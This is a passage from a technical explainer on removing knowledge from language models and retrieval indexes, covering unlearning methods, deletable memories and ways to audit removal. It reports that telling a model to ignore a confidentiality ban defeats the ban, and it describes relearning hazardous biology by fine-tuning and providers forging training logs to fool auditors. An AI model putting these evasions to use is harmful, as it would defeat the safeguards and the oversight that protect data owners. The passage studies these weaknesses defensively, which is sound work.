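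Some of that rise probably did not come from recovered knowledge. The same model's score on the authors it was supposed to remember went from 19.1% to 63.0%, which suggests that unlearning had damaged its general ability to answer questions and that the memory partly made up for the damage. It is also unclear whether the memory covered the forgotten authors at all. The dataset description implies that it did, but a figure caption says that it had no record of "the forget entity". Across all six models, the memory added an average of 4 points on forgotten authors and 22 on retained ones, which fits the caption better. The experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a forgetting score for the model alone is a poor guide to what the whole system has forgotten.

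The search tool on its own lowered the scores for both forgotten and retained authors. With the tool, the Qwen models returned empty answers to between 24.5% and 58% of questions about forgotten authors. An evaluator who looked only at the forget set could have mistaken this malfunction for successful unlearning.

### A clean index and untouched weights

Now suppose the company deletes every passage about the bakery and leaves the model unchanged. A user asks who owned it, and the search returns articles about other shops. Whether the model then answers from memory depends largely on its instructions.

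In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models of the time correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions for which the retrieved text didn't contain enough information. They attribute most of this to knowledge from training. Some answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the text supplied one missing link in a chain of facts. Retrieval also made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%.

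A strict instruction changes the picture. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion weights to use only the retrieved passages and to abstain if these were insufficient. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. Fasolino's small model was just as obedient. When Setiawan edited one passage so that it supported a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Only 3% of them gave the correct answer, which comes to

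0.416 × 0.03 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2% of all the questions. These models almost never overrode a passage from memory. But the instruction only keeps the memory quiet, and the company could lose the effect the next time someone rewrites the prompt.

Larger models also tend to answer from the text they are given, even when it is wrong. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence that contradicted the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models had already answered before seeing the sentence, the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5 dropped to about 85%. Telling the models to use their own knowledge, which any user can do with one line in the prompt, had a much larger effect. They then followed the sentence only 6%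 to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Well-known facts are harder to override. Once Llama 4 Maverick had committed to an answer, a contradicting sentence changed it 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects and 53.8% for the most popular. The quality of the text also matters. Longpre and others found in 2021 that models kept their memorised answer about 47% of the time when a passage had a wrong name swapped in. Xie and others later found that models followed fluent passages about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence, since the rest of a passage with one swapped name still fits the original person. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that less plausible passages make models rely more on what they learned in training.

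A cleaned index therefore gives the least protection for a famous novel, which the model knows well. The baker is obscure, so an article about another shop could easily make the assistant replace the right name with a wrong one, and it may then say the wrong person went bankrupt. The model's memory is also unreliable. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), three open-weight models answered questions before seeing the relevant document. Their answers conflicted with the document for 39% to 54% of questions in Natural Questions, a general test set, and for 78% to 82% of questions about news articles. Newer models will do better on Natural Questions, but many questions about a news story are hard for any model without the story.

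These are all ordinary models, which store facts in their weights. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* tested a model trained to look facts up in a database instead. That model still produced the deleted answer from its weights after only 0.11% of 12,228 deletions.

### Index entries that impose secrecy

An operator that can't change a model's weights can try to stop the model from discussing what it has learned by adding confidentiality entries to the index, which Wang and colleagues call RAG-based unlearning. For a subject such as Harry Potter, the model itself writes descriptions from five angles so that differently worded questions will match. For a single training document, the entry contains the document itself. GPT-4o drafts the ban on discussing the subject or document, and the operator tests the ban on the model and has it redrafted if the model still answers.

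The scheme needs both the descriptions and the ban. Llama-2-7b-chat withheld the target 5.2% of the time with the descriptions alone. With the ban alone, the rate was 22.5%, because the search seldom found the ban. With both, it was about 99%.

Wang and colleagues tested the scheme on 100 Wikipedia topics, with five questions each, and had GPT-4o judge whether the model had "forgotten" the topic. The success rate was 99.2% for GPT-4o, 99.5% for Gemini and 99.8% for Llama-2-7b-chat. For individual training documents, which they could test only on Llama, it was 100%. Gradient ascent on the same Llama model had success rates of 35.9% for topics and 75.8% for documents. It took 79 minutes to process five topics, compared with about one minute for the index entries. Rewording the questions hardly lowered the scheme's success rate, and with common jailbreak prompts it stayed above 87%.

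These figures measure how well the model follows instructions. The judge counts a refusal as forgetting, and the entry includes an instruction to refuse, so an obedient model will score close to 100% whatever its weights contain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model still retains the knowledge. They also ran a membership inference test, which picked out 4.1% of the target texts before the change and about 1.3% afterwards, close to the 1% expected from guessing. The weights were identical both times, so the drop can only have come from the text added to the prompt. An auditor who tests the assistant through its normal interface could likewise mistake the effect of the prompt for removal of the knowledge.

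Anyone who runs their own copy of the open-weight model can bypass the index, which the scheme assumes users can't do. The ban can also fail inside the company's service. When Wang and colleagues gave an attacker the ban's full content and the attacker told the model to ignore it, the ban's success rate fell to about 20%. They consider such a leak unlikely because providers restrict access to the index.

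For the baker, the scheme partly defeats its purpose. If the company treats the newspaper article as the document to forget, the new entry contains the article and puts the personal data back in the index the company has just cleaned. A later search for leftover copies would find the entry, and deleting it would lift the ban. A general description is enough for the book or the virology papers, so the scheme could serve as a stopgap in those cases while the company works on the weights.

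### Unlearned models that can't use a supplied text

Removing knowledge from the weights can also go too far and leave the model unable to use relevant text it is given. The company may want vetted staff to search the virology archive with the assistant's help. A reader who has bought the book may paste in a chapter and ask about it, and the baker may upload the old court papers for a summary. In each case the model should work from the text provided.

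Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, found that unlearning often destroys a model's ability to use forgotten information when it appears in the prompt. They applied six unlearning methods to TOFU, then asked about the forgotten authors with the correct answer in the prompt. On Gemma-2B-IT, a small model, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%, and RMU, gradient ascent and GradDiff brought it close to zero. When one passage stated that an author had grown up in Karachi, the NPO model answered Tokyo and the RMU model produced a string of repeated letters. Peng and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty on the forgotten answer carrying over to prompts that contain it. Ling and colleagues saw a similar failure when they put hazardous text in front of harmless questions.

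The remedy is a third term in the training loss:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain + λ · L_context

L_context = average over the forget set of KL(p_new(· | q, c) ‖ p_orig(· | q, c))

Here q is a question, c is a passage containing the answer, and p_new and p_orig are the probabilities that the current and original models give to each possible next token. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The new term trains the model to respond to a question accompanied by its passage as it did before unlearning, while the forget term still penalises the answer when there is no passage. The weight λ sets the strength of the new term.

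Peng and colleagues added the term to three methods. One of them, UNDIAL, trains the model towards altered answers instead of penalising the original ones. The table gives a judge model's scores on a scale of 0 to 1, first without the new term and then with it. Lower scores are better when the prompt has no passage, and higher scores are better when it has one.

| Model and method | No passage in the prompt | Passage in the prompt |
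|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 |

The term's side effects were small. The NPO models revealed slightly more when given no passage, and the RMU models scored two or three points lower on general usefulness. Longer or contradictory passages lowered the scores, but the scores stayed well above those of the unmodified methods. The tests covered models of up to 8 billion weights and relied mainly on invented facts learned in fine-tuning, so the term's effect on knowledge learned in pretraining is less certain.

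Peng and colleagues intend the method for "benign but protected" content, a description that fits the baker's records and the book. For the virology papers, the new term would deliberately restore the ability that Shumailov and colleagues warn about. Vetted staff would get a model that could interpret their archive, and so would anyone else whose search got past the filter. Leaving the term out would offer little protection, though, because light retraining undid most of RMU's effect in Łucki and colleagues' test.

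## Designing systems so that knowledge can be removed later

A developer who expects removal requests can prepare before training by keeping contested material in a part of the system where it can be deleted. That part can be a searchable store, as in retrieval-augmented generation, or a block of weights trained only on the contested material.

### SILO and the split by licence

In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained early models of this kind, with 1.3 billion weights, on text with little copyright risk, such as court opinions, old books and openly licensed code. They put riskier text, including news, recent books and emails, in a datastore that the models use only when they run.

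Their main retrieval method works token by token. For every token in the datastore, the system stores the token and a vector that represents the text before it. To predict the next token of an answer, it finds the stored vectors closest to the vector of the text so far and turns the tokens that followed them into a second set of probabilities. The final prediction mixes the two sets:

P(y | x) = λ · P_model(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_datastore(y | x)

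Deleting a book means deleting one entry for each of its tokens. After that, the book can't influence any prediction.

Min and colleagues compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text that SILO's training data covered poorly or not at all, SILO averaged 19.0 without its datastore and Pythia averaged 11.3. Adding the datastore lowered SILO's average to 12.0, which closed 91% of the gap. Pasting retrieved text into the prompt, as the company's assistant does, lowered it only to 16.9, which closed 27%. A model still processes pasted text with its weights, and SILO's weights worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

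The 91% figure is generous because each test used a datastore built from the same kind of text as the test itself, with up to a billion entries, while Pythia had no datastore. Pythia with a datastore still beat SILO. For copyrighted books, the datastore closed only 28% of the gap.

Min and colleagues tested deletion from SILO's datastore using the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity on each novel with the other six in the datastore, then again without them. Average perplexity rose from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 they measured with no datastore.

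This split is based on copyright, so it would suit the publisher but might not protect the baker. SILO's training text included 27 billion tokens of legal documents, and Min and colleagues did not filter out personal information. A public-domain bankruptcy ruling could put the baker's name into the weights without infringing copyright. Min and colleagues also caution that SILO can copy text from the datastore as long as it remains there.

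### MUNKEY, a memory built for deletion

SILO never trains on the contested text. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Models Designed to Forget*, do train on items that may have to go, but steer what is specific to each item into a memory with deletable entries. Their method, MUNKEY, classifies images, for example photographs of skin conditions. It works as follows:

1. A separate network, whose weights stay fixed, converts each training image into a key, an embedding used to find similar images.
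2. The memory pairs each key with a token, a list of 128 numbers that training can adjust.
3. The model receives an image together with its token and predicts the label. Training adjusts the model's weights and the token at the same time.
4. Training sometimes hides the image or the token, so that the model can't rely on one and ignore the other. For the skin photographs, it hides the image 30% of the time and the token 10%.
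5. A new image will have no token of its own. To prepare for this, training replaces the token 20% of the time with an average of the tokens of 2 to 16 similar images. It leaves those tokens unchanged during that step, which stops details of one image from ending up in another image's entry.
6. To classify a new image, the system finds the four nearest keys, runs the model once with each of their tokens and averages the results.

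To forget an image, the operator deletes its key and token. The weights don't change, and the operator needs neither the image nor its label. Deletion is almost instant, whereas the methods that change a finished model took between 23 and 313 seconds on the skin photographs. Laguna and colleagues delete an entry by masking it so that the search can't return it. Like a tombstone in a vector database, the mask leaves the data in storage, so an operator legally required to erase the data would have to do that separately.

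They deleted a random 10% of the training images and compared the resulting model with one of the same design retrained without those images. The membership score is the chance that a membership inference test ranks a deleted image above one the model never saw, so 50% is no better than guessing. Each cell gives MUNKEY's result after deletion, followed by the retrained model's.

| Dataset | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on deleted images | Membership score |
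|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions (DermaMNIST) | 81.1 / 81.3 | 84.0 / 80.3 | 51.2 / 50.0 |
| 10 kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 92.6 / 92.4 | 92.5 / 92.1 | 51.4 / 49.9 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 76.6 / 76.2 | 80.8 / 76.1 | 53.3 / 49.9 |

A model retrained without the deleted images still recognises most of them because it has learned from similar ones, so high accuracy on deleted images is not in itself a failure. But on two of the datasets, MUNKEY's accuracy on these images is about four points higher than the retrained model's, so some trace of them remains. Across four measures, MUNKEY's results on the skin photographs differed from retraining by an average of 1.27 points, compared with 2.93 for the best method that changes a finished model. When only 2% of the images were deleted, MUNKEY was only slightly closer to retraining (1.57 against 1.61).

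Most of these tests used a network of 5.5 million weights. The membership score on CIFAR-10 rose to 55.6% with a network of 86 million. Language models are far larger still, which is a reason for caution about scaling up the method.

### Why an editable memory isn't enough

Laguna and colleagues also tried a simpler design that resembles the company's assistant more closely. It combines an ordinary classifier with a searchable memory of training images and their labels, and adds up the evidence from both:

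score = s_classifier + α · log p_memory

The model learns α along with the classifier's weights. Another variant, Direct Key, gives the model the fixed key itself instead of a trainable token. In both variants, forgetting means deleting entries from the memory. The figures are for the skin photographs and come from a separate set of runs, so MUNKEY's figures differ slightly from those above.

| Design | Accuracy on deleted images, after deletion / retrained | Membership score, after deletion / retrained |
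|---|---|---|
| Classifier plus memory | 100.0 / 75.5 | 61.5 / 49.3 |
| Direct Key | 99.3 / 80.1 | 61.8 / 48.3 |
| MUNKEY | 84.1 / 80.1 | 52.2 / 50.5 |

After deletion, the classifier with a memory still labelled every deleted image correctly. Each image had been stored in the memory but had also shaped the classifier's weights during training, and nothing in the training favoured keeping the image's details in the memory. Deleting the memory entry therefore did not remove the image's effect on the weights. In Direct Key, training cannot adjust anything in the memory, so whatever the model learns about a particular image has to go into the weights.

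MUNKEY also trains its weights on every image, but it gives each image a trainable token to absorb its details, and the model must often work without that token. Laguna and colleagues call this separation a bias built into the design, not a formal guarantee. Their evidence comes from the model's outputs, and Shone and Dunlap's work on language models showed that a model can retain much that its outputs don't reveal. With the memory switched off, the membership score stayed near 51%, but accuracy on the skin photographs fell to about 38%. A model this inaccurate may reveal little about its training data even if traces remain.

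A plain nearest-neighbour search over the stored images has no trained classifier that could retain traces of deleted ones. It was 74.6% accurate on new skin photographs, compared with 81.1% for MUNKEY, so the training that improves accuracy also makes forgetting difficult.

All these results concern image classifiers, where each photograph is one entry. Laguna and colleagues leave language models to future work, because someone would first have to decide what a removable memory covers. For example, the baker's name could appear in separate entries for the article, the trade register and the court notice.

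### Language models that look facts up

For text, one answer is to make the fact the unit of removal. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, store facts in a database and leave them out of the training loss. The loss skips the set F of tokens that state a looked-up value:

L = − sum over tokens t not in F of log π(y_t | earlier text)

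If a sentence names the owner of a bakery, the model learns to query the database for the name and is not rewarded for predicting it. Zhao and colleagues report that their models compete with significantly larger ones on standard benchmarks, presumably because they use less of their capacity to store facts.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* examined a model of this type and found that leaks came mostly from surviving database entries and rarely from the weights. With this design, removing a fact means finding every copy of it in an index, which is more manageable than removing it from weights. The design works best for discrete facts such as the baker's name. It is less suited to a novel's prose or skill in virology, because neither is a list of facts whose values can be masked.

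Zhao and colleagues build the database from the training corpus. *KARLA* (2026) is for users who already have a knowledge base and want the model to answer from it, and it generates its training examples from that knowledge base. MUNKEY's ablation suggests checking whether the model still states facts that appeared in the training examples after those facts are deleted from the knowledge base.

*Mixture-of-Memories* stores each fact as an entry with a search key, the answer and a record of its source. Adding entries doesn't change the base model's weights. The source record would let the company find every fact taken from the newspaper article, but the same fact taken from the register would have a different source record. The keys come from the model's internal activations, so the company would have to recompute them if it replaced or retrained the model.

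### Experts and adapters that can be left out

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to keep each owner's data in a separate expert. The developer first trains a model with 7 billion weights on public text. Each owner then trains one new expert on private data alongside a frozen copy of the public model, changing only that expert and its entry in the router. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the developer can combine them without training them together.

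Leaving an expert out removes its data completely, since no other weights were trained on it. When Shi and colleagues dropped the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks. The guarantee depends on how cleanly the data was divided beforehand. A classifier had sorted news from other web pages, and any article it missed would have gone into the public model's training data.

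With seven private collections added, the average score over 31 tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4. A smaller version with three private collections shows the performance lost to separation. It scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained freely on all the same data with about twice the compute. At equal compute, the freely trained model was trained on half the data and scored 46.3.

An expert is a coarse unit of removal. To delete one newspaper article, the developer would have to drop the whole news expert, which was trained on 50 billion tokens, or retrain it. SISA's shards have the same problem.

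A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' documents can use smaller units called adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow side of B and A is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. With one adapter per customer, the company can delete a departing customer's file and return to the exact base model it started from. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work that used adapters this way for access control and opt-outs. Deleting a single document still requires retraining that customer's adapter, which is a small job. The separation fails if the company merges adapters into the shared weights or trains the shared model on answers that an adapter helped to produce.

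### Neurons reserved for one subject

Hazardous knowledge is spread across unlabelled text from many owners, so a developer has to sort it during training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to do this by controlling which weights a piece of text can change. In one experiment on a model with 0.7 billion weights, training steered what the model learned from 20 virology-related tokens into 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on biology text from the WMDP project by 0.182 (about 20% in perplexity), even after some retraining on virology, and by 0.032 (about 3%) on general educational text. The effect extended beyond the 20 tokens, but a model with 20% higher perplexity is still far from ignorant of virology.

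Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the technique and called it selective gradient masking. They reserve some neurons and attention heads for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

- Text labelled as belonging to the subject runs through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
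- Text with no clear label trains the model normally.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The method's advantage over filtering the data is in how it handles unlabelled articles. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it. With masking, the reserved neurons already respond to biology, so an unlabelled biology article changes mostly those neurons, and zeroing their weights removes most of what the model learned from it.

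Shilov and colleagues used masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. They had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology to bring it back to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model that had never seen the biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles also needed 92 million, so masking worked nearly as well as never teaching the subject. Masking required about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. The model is very small by current standards, though leakage into the other weights shrank as they scaled test models from 8 to 64 million weights.

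### Speed, closed-book answers and labels

Designs that keep knowledge outside the main weights usually need more computation per answer. Both of SILO's retrieval methods were considerably slower than the model alone. A larger datastore improved predictions but slowed them further. A FlexOlmo model with three active experts used 2.5 times the compute of an ordinary model with 7 billion weights. In its standard form, MUNKEY runs its model four times per image and also runs the network that computes the key.

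Because these models are designed to look facts up, they are also weak without their stores. If the company switched to one and its database failed, the assistant would lose answers that an ordinary model could have given from memory.

Labelling is the hardest requirement to meet. Min and colleagues relied on licence information attached to each source, and Shilov and colleagues relied on a classifier that recognises biology. Both work because someone could name the contested category in advance. But the baker's article looked like any other local news until the baker objected, so only designs that make every item or fact removable would have helped. These designs are the least developed for language models.

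### Models that have already been trained

Most of these methods have to be in place before training and can't help a company that downloads a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, offer a partial exception for mixture-of-experts models. Their method, REX, moves hazardous knowledge into new experts that the developer can detach. For each existing expert i, it compares how often the router picks that expert for hazardous text and for general text:

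Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general)

REX copies the experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and general text updates only the originals, whose hazardous knowledge fades because training no longer reinforces it. The developer then removes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, detaching the hazardous experts lowered the WMDP biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by less than 3. After ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, the biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. But REX reattaches the hazardous experts for this fine-tuning and removes them again before release, so relearned knowledge can collect in experts that the public never receives. An outsider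 who fine-tunes the released model has no such experts to detach, so the result is better evidence that the model resists relearning during the developer's own later training than that it resists tampering.

REX needs a mixture-of-experts model and a body of text that represents the unwanted subject. The company might be able to use it for the virology papers, but not for one baker's name.

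## Checking and proving that something was removed

Suppose the company has deleted the newspaper article, the book and the virology papers from its index and run an unlearning method on its model. It now needs tests that would catch its own mistakes. The baker, the publisher and the reviewer also need evidence that the company isn't lying, since it could save compute and avoid collateral loss by leaving the model as it is. The index can provide fairly strong evidence for both purposes, but the weights can't.

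### What an auditor can inspect in an index

The simplest record is a deletion log, which lists the key of every deleted passage, the time and the person who gave the command. To make later tampering visible, each entry can include a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the content of the entry before it. Altering an old entry then changes every hash after it, which an auditor who kept a copy of the latest one will notice. The passage keys are enough to identify what was deleted, so the log should not contain the name of the person the passages describe. Hashing the name doesn't hide it, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

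A log records commands, but a command can fail without an error message, as with the mistyped keys on Azure. Counting the passages in the index provides a second check. If the index held 1,000,000 passages before the company deleted 50 and the crawler added 1,200, the new total should be 1,001,150. A different total reveals a problem, but a matching total doesn't show that the company deleted the correct 50 passages.

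An auditor who has the removed text can search for it by hash and by embedding. Ordinary similarity search can miss entries, so the auditor should ask for an exhaustive comparison. With 384 numbers per embedding, comparing one query with a million passages takes 384 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second. Someone then has to read the closest matches.

The company can also plant invented passages, each with a unique phrase, and delete them by its usual procedure. It can then search for those phrases in the caches, the agents' notes and a restored backup to test whether the procedure deletes copies that nobody thought to list.

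### Proving that a passage is absent from a snapshot

A cryptographic commitment lets the company prove that a passage is missing without showing the auditor all the others. A common design, the Merkle tree, works like this:

1. The company hashes every passage in a snapshot of the index and sorts the hashes.
2. It hashes them together in neighbouring pairs, then pairs up the results, and continues until one hash is left. It publishes this hash, the root, with a date.
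3. The auditor computes the hash h of the removed passage. The company returns the two entries a and b between which h would have to lie, with a < h < b, and the intermediate hashes that link them to the root.
4. The auditor recomputes the root. If it matches and a and b are next to each other, h is not between them.

A tree for a million passages has 20 levels, so each entry needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, and the whole proof is about 1.3 kilobytes. The proof works only if the company sorted the list, since a dishonest one could hide h out of order. The auditor can check that all the hashes, a 32-megabyte file, are in order, or insist on a sparse Merkle tree, which gives every possible hash a fixed position.

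Even a valid proof covers only one exact string in the snapshot behind the root. It does not cover an edited copy of the article, the trade register that names the baker, or a second copy that the company may have in a test index. The company could also commit to a clean snapshot and answer users from another one. To make that harder, the auditor can query the live service and demand proof that each retrieved passage belongs to the committed snapshot. This would expose a different index only if a query happened to retrieve a passage missing from that snapshot. The company also needs a new root after every crawl.

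### Comparing an unlearned model with models that never saw the item

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides checks on models into behavioural ones, which examine what a model does, and parametric ones, which examine its weights or how training produced them.

The natural standard for either is a model retrained without the item, but a company that could afford to retrain would use the new model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, point out that the person who asked for the removal doesn't have a retrained model either. The tester would also need more than one, to know how much retrained models differ by chance. The comparison is practical for small models and for data added in fine-tuning, so the company can learn more from it about a removal method than about one removal from a large model.

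Membership inference reduces the comparison to one item at a time. A strong version takes the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer for that item and rescales it:

s = log(p / (1 − p))

The tester prepares one group of models that trained on the item and then unlearned it, and another group that never saw it. A normal distribution fitted to each group's scores shows which group the audited model resembles:

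Λ = N(s; μ_unlearned, σ_unlearned) / N(s; μ_never, σ_never)

Suppose p is 0.9, so s is about 2.2. If scores centre on 0 for models that never saw the item and on 2 for unlearned models, both with a standard deviation of 1, then Λ is about 11. This means the score is about eleven times as likely for an unlearned model as for one that never saw the item. After a perfect removal, the two distributions would coincide and Λ would be 1 for any score.

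Without these reference models, the tester can only judge whether p looks suspiciously high, but the trade register or a good guess could also explain a high p. Morris and colleagues' doubts about very large training sets also apply here.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses membership inference to test a whole unlearning method. In each run, the auditor picks half of a set of data batches at random. The model trains on that half and then unlearns it, but never sees the other half. The auditor then guesses from the unlearned model which batches it trained on. Random guessing would get 10 out of 20 right on average, so consistently getting 18 right would mean that traces of the unlearned data remain. The average score gives a lower bound on ε, which limits the error in certified removal.

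They tried this on CIFAR-100 images and Shakespeare's text. For two methods with proved guarantees, the bounds were very small and consistent with the guarantees. For four methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent and further training on the retain set, the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a certificate that weak would be useless. The bound applies to all the batches jointly and can grow with their number, so it doesn't measure how much any single item leaks. A high bound refutes a claimed guarantee, but because it is only a lower bound, a low value may just mean that the auditor guessed badly.

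The auditor has to be able to run training and unlearning repeatedly, and to know the starting weights and the data order. Nobody will do that for pretraining a language model, but the company could do it for the adapters it trains on customers' documents.

### Canaries

Canaries are invented items added to the training data so that they can be tested for later. A sentence that gives a fictitious baker a random six-digit licence number works well, because a model that never saw it has one chance in a million of producing the number. The company could plant a hundred such sentences, make the model unlearn them together with the newspaper article, and count how many of the numbers it can still complete. Another hundred sentences, kept out of the training data, would serve as a control.

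Canaries have to be planted before training, so the company can't add them to a model it has downloaded. It can put them in its own fine-tuning data, but given Deeb and Roger's findings on fine-tuned facts, a good result there would overstate how well the method works. A canary also appears in one place and one wording, whereas the baker's name may appear in many.

Data owners who distrust a provider can plant items to check whether it removes their data. In the usual scheme, called backdoor verification, an owner contributes some items with deliberately wrong labels and later asks the provider to remove them. A model that still gives the wrong labels has not unlearned the items. However, the provider learns from the request which items the owner will test. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) shows that a provider can get past existing schemes with some fine-tuning. In its own scheme, IndirectVerify,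 the owner plants related samples, asks for the removal of the "trigger" samples, and tests a separate "reaction" sample, whose result depends on whether the triggers influenced the model.

### What a clean leak test allows

The most accessible check is to question the model and look for the removed material in its answers. Suppose the company puts 300 questions, drawn at random from its users' traffic, to the unlearned model, and no answer contains removed material. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of 300 clean answers is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

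p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the leak rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million such questions would produce about 10,000 leaks. To lower the bound to one leak in a million questions, the company would need about three million clean answers. The calculation assumes that the company recognises every leak. If its judge catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 1.2%.

A random sample is a poor way to check for the baker's name, since hardly anyone asks about a bakery that closed in 2009. Questions about its owner could bring up the name every time and still be too rare to appear among the 300. The bound applies only to random questions from the same traffic, so it doesn't cover questions chosen to find a leak, as in the adaptive questioning by Gupta and colleagues.

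The company should therefore run a separate test with retrieval off, using several answer formats and questions written to draw out the name. It should report the worst leak it finds without a percentage bound, because nobody knows what population those questions represent.

### Why the weights can't prove a removal

A leak refutes a claim of removal. Confirming one by inspecting the weights is impossible, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Their argument applies to ordinary training in small batches:

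1. At each step, the computer works out how every item in the batch would change the weights and applies the average.
2. Two different batches can have almost the same average.
3. An operator that logged its training run can find every step whose batch contained the baker's article. For each one, it can look for a batch without the article that would have changed the weights in the same way.
4. It writes the substitutes into the log and leaves every recorded set of weights as it was. The log now describes a run that never used the article and ends with the same model.
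5. The same weights can therefore result from training with the article or without it, so the weights alone can't settle which happened.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They also show why it gets easier with larger batches. If σ² is the variance of the updates from single items and b is the size of the batch, then

P(batch average is at least ε from the overall mean) ≤ σ² / (b·ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is at most 10% for batches of 1,000 and at most 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of the mean differ by at most 2ε, so one can replace the other.

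An auditor who replays a training log has to tolerate small differences because hardware introduces rounding errors, and a forged step can fall within that tolerance. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each step that had used a particular image, they drew random batches without that image and kept the one that best reproduced the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew all the substitute batches from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

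This network is much smaller than a language model, and they concede that a stricter check might catch their particular attack. But the logical point doesn't depend on the size of the network. They conclude that the only auditable claim an operator can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny. Certified methods also need such an audit, because the certificate is worthless if the operator never ran the certified algorithm.

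How much this matters depends on what the requester wants. Forging is easiest for an item that barely affects the average, and Thudi and colleagues suggest that a training run that is easy to forge may leak less about individual items. The biosecurity reviewer cares about what the model can do, so has little reason to worry about which batches produced it. But someone who wants to know whether the company used their data can't find out from the weights.

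### Retraining that passes an audit and keeps the information

If the process is what counts, the obvious evidence is a record of retraining that an auditor can replay. For each step t, the record contains the weights w_t, the batch d_t and the update rule g. Zhang, Chen and colleagues set out the two conditions that it has to meet:

‖w_t − g(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ ε (the step is reproducible)

d_t ∩ F = ∅ (the batch contains nothing from the forget set F)

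They then show how a dishonest provider can meet both conditions, even with ε set to zero. The provider retrains the model only on retained data, but whenever the original run used an item from the forget set, it substitutes the most similar retained item with the same label, or searches for a batch that changes the weights in nearly the same way as the original batch did. The provider really performs every step, so an auditor who replays the run finds nothing wrong. Backdoor verification should also pass, since the retraining uses no planted items. The provider can save computation by editing the original log instead of retraining, as in Thudi and colleagues' attack, but this works only if the auditor tolerates small errors.

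The attack relies on the provider's freedom to choose the batches. Full-batch training removes that freedom because every step uses all the data. Large models can't be trained that way, but an auditor could require the provider to commit to the retained data and then shuffle it with a random number that neither side controls.

The danger also depends on what the provider wants to keep. These substitutions suit classifiers, because training on a similar image with the same label has nearly the same effect. The closest text to the newspaper article might be a syndicated copy that also names the baker, in which case the company's forget set was incomplete. If the closest text is an article about another bakery, the model can learn about bankruptcies from it but not who owned the shop on Mill Street. It is therefore hard to keep an unusual fact in the model by training on data that doesn't contain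 it. General competence in virology is easier to keep, because many retained papers cover parts of it.

### Proofs of unlearning and what they cost

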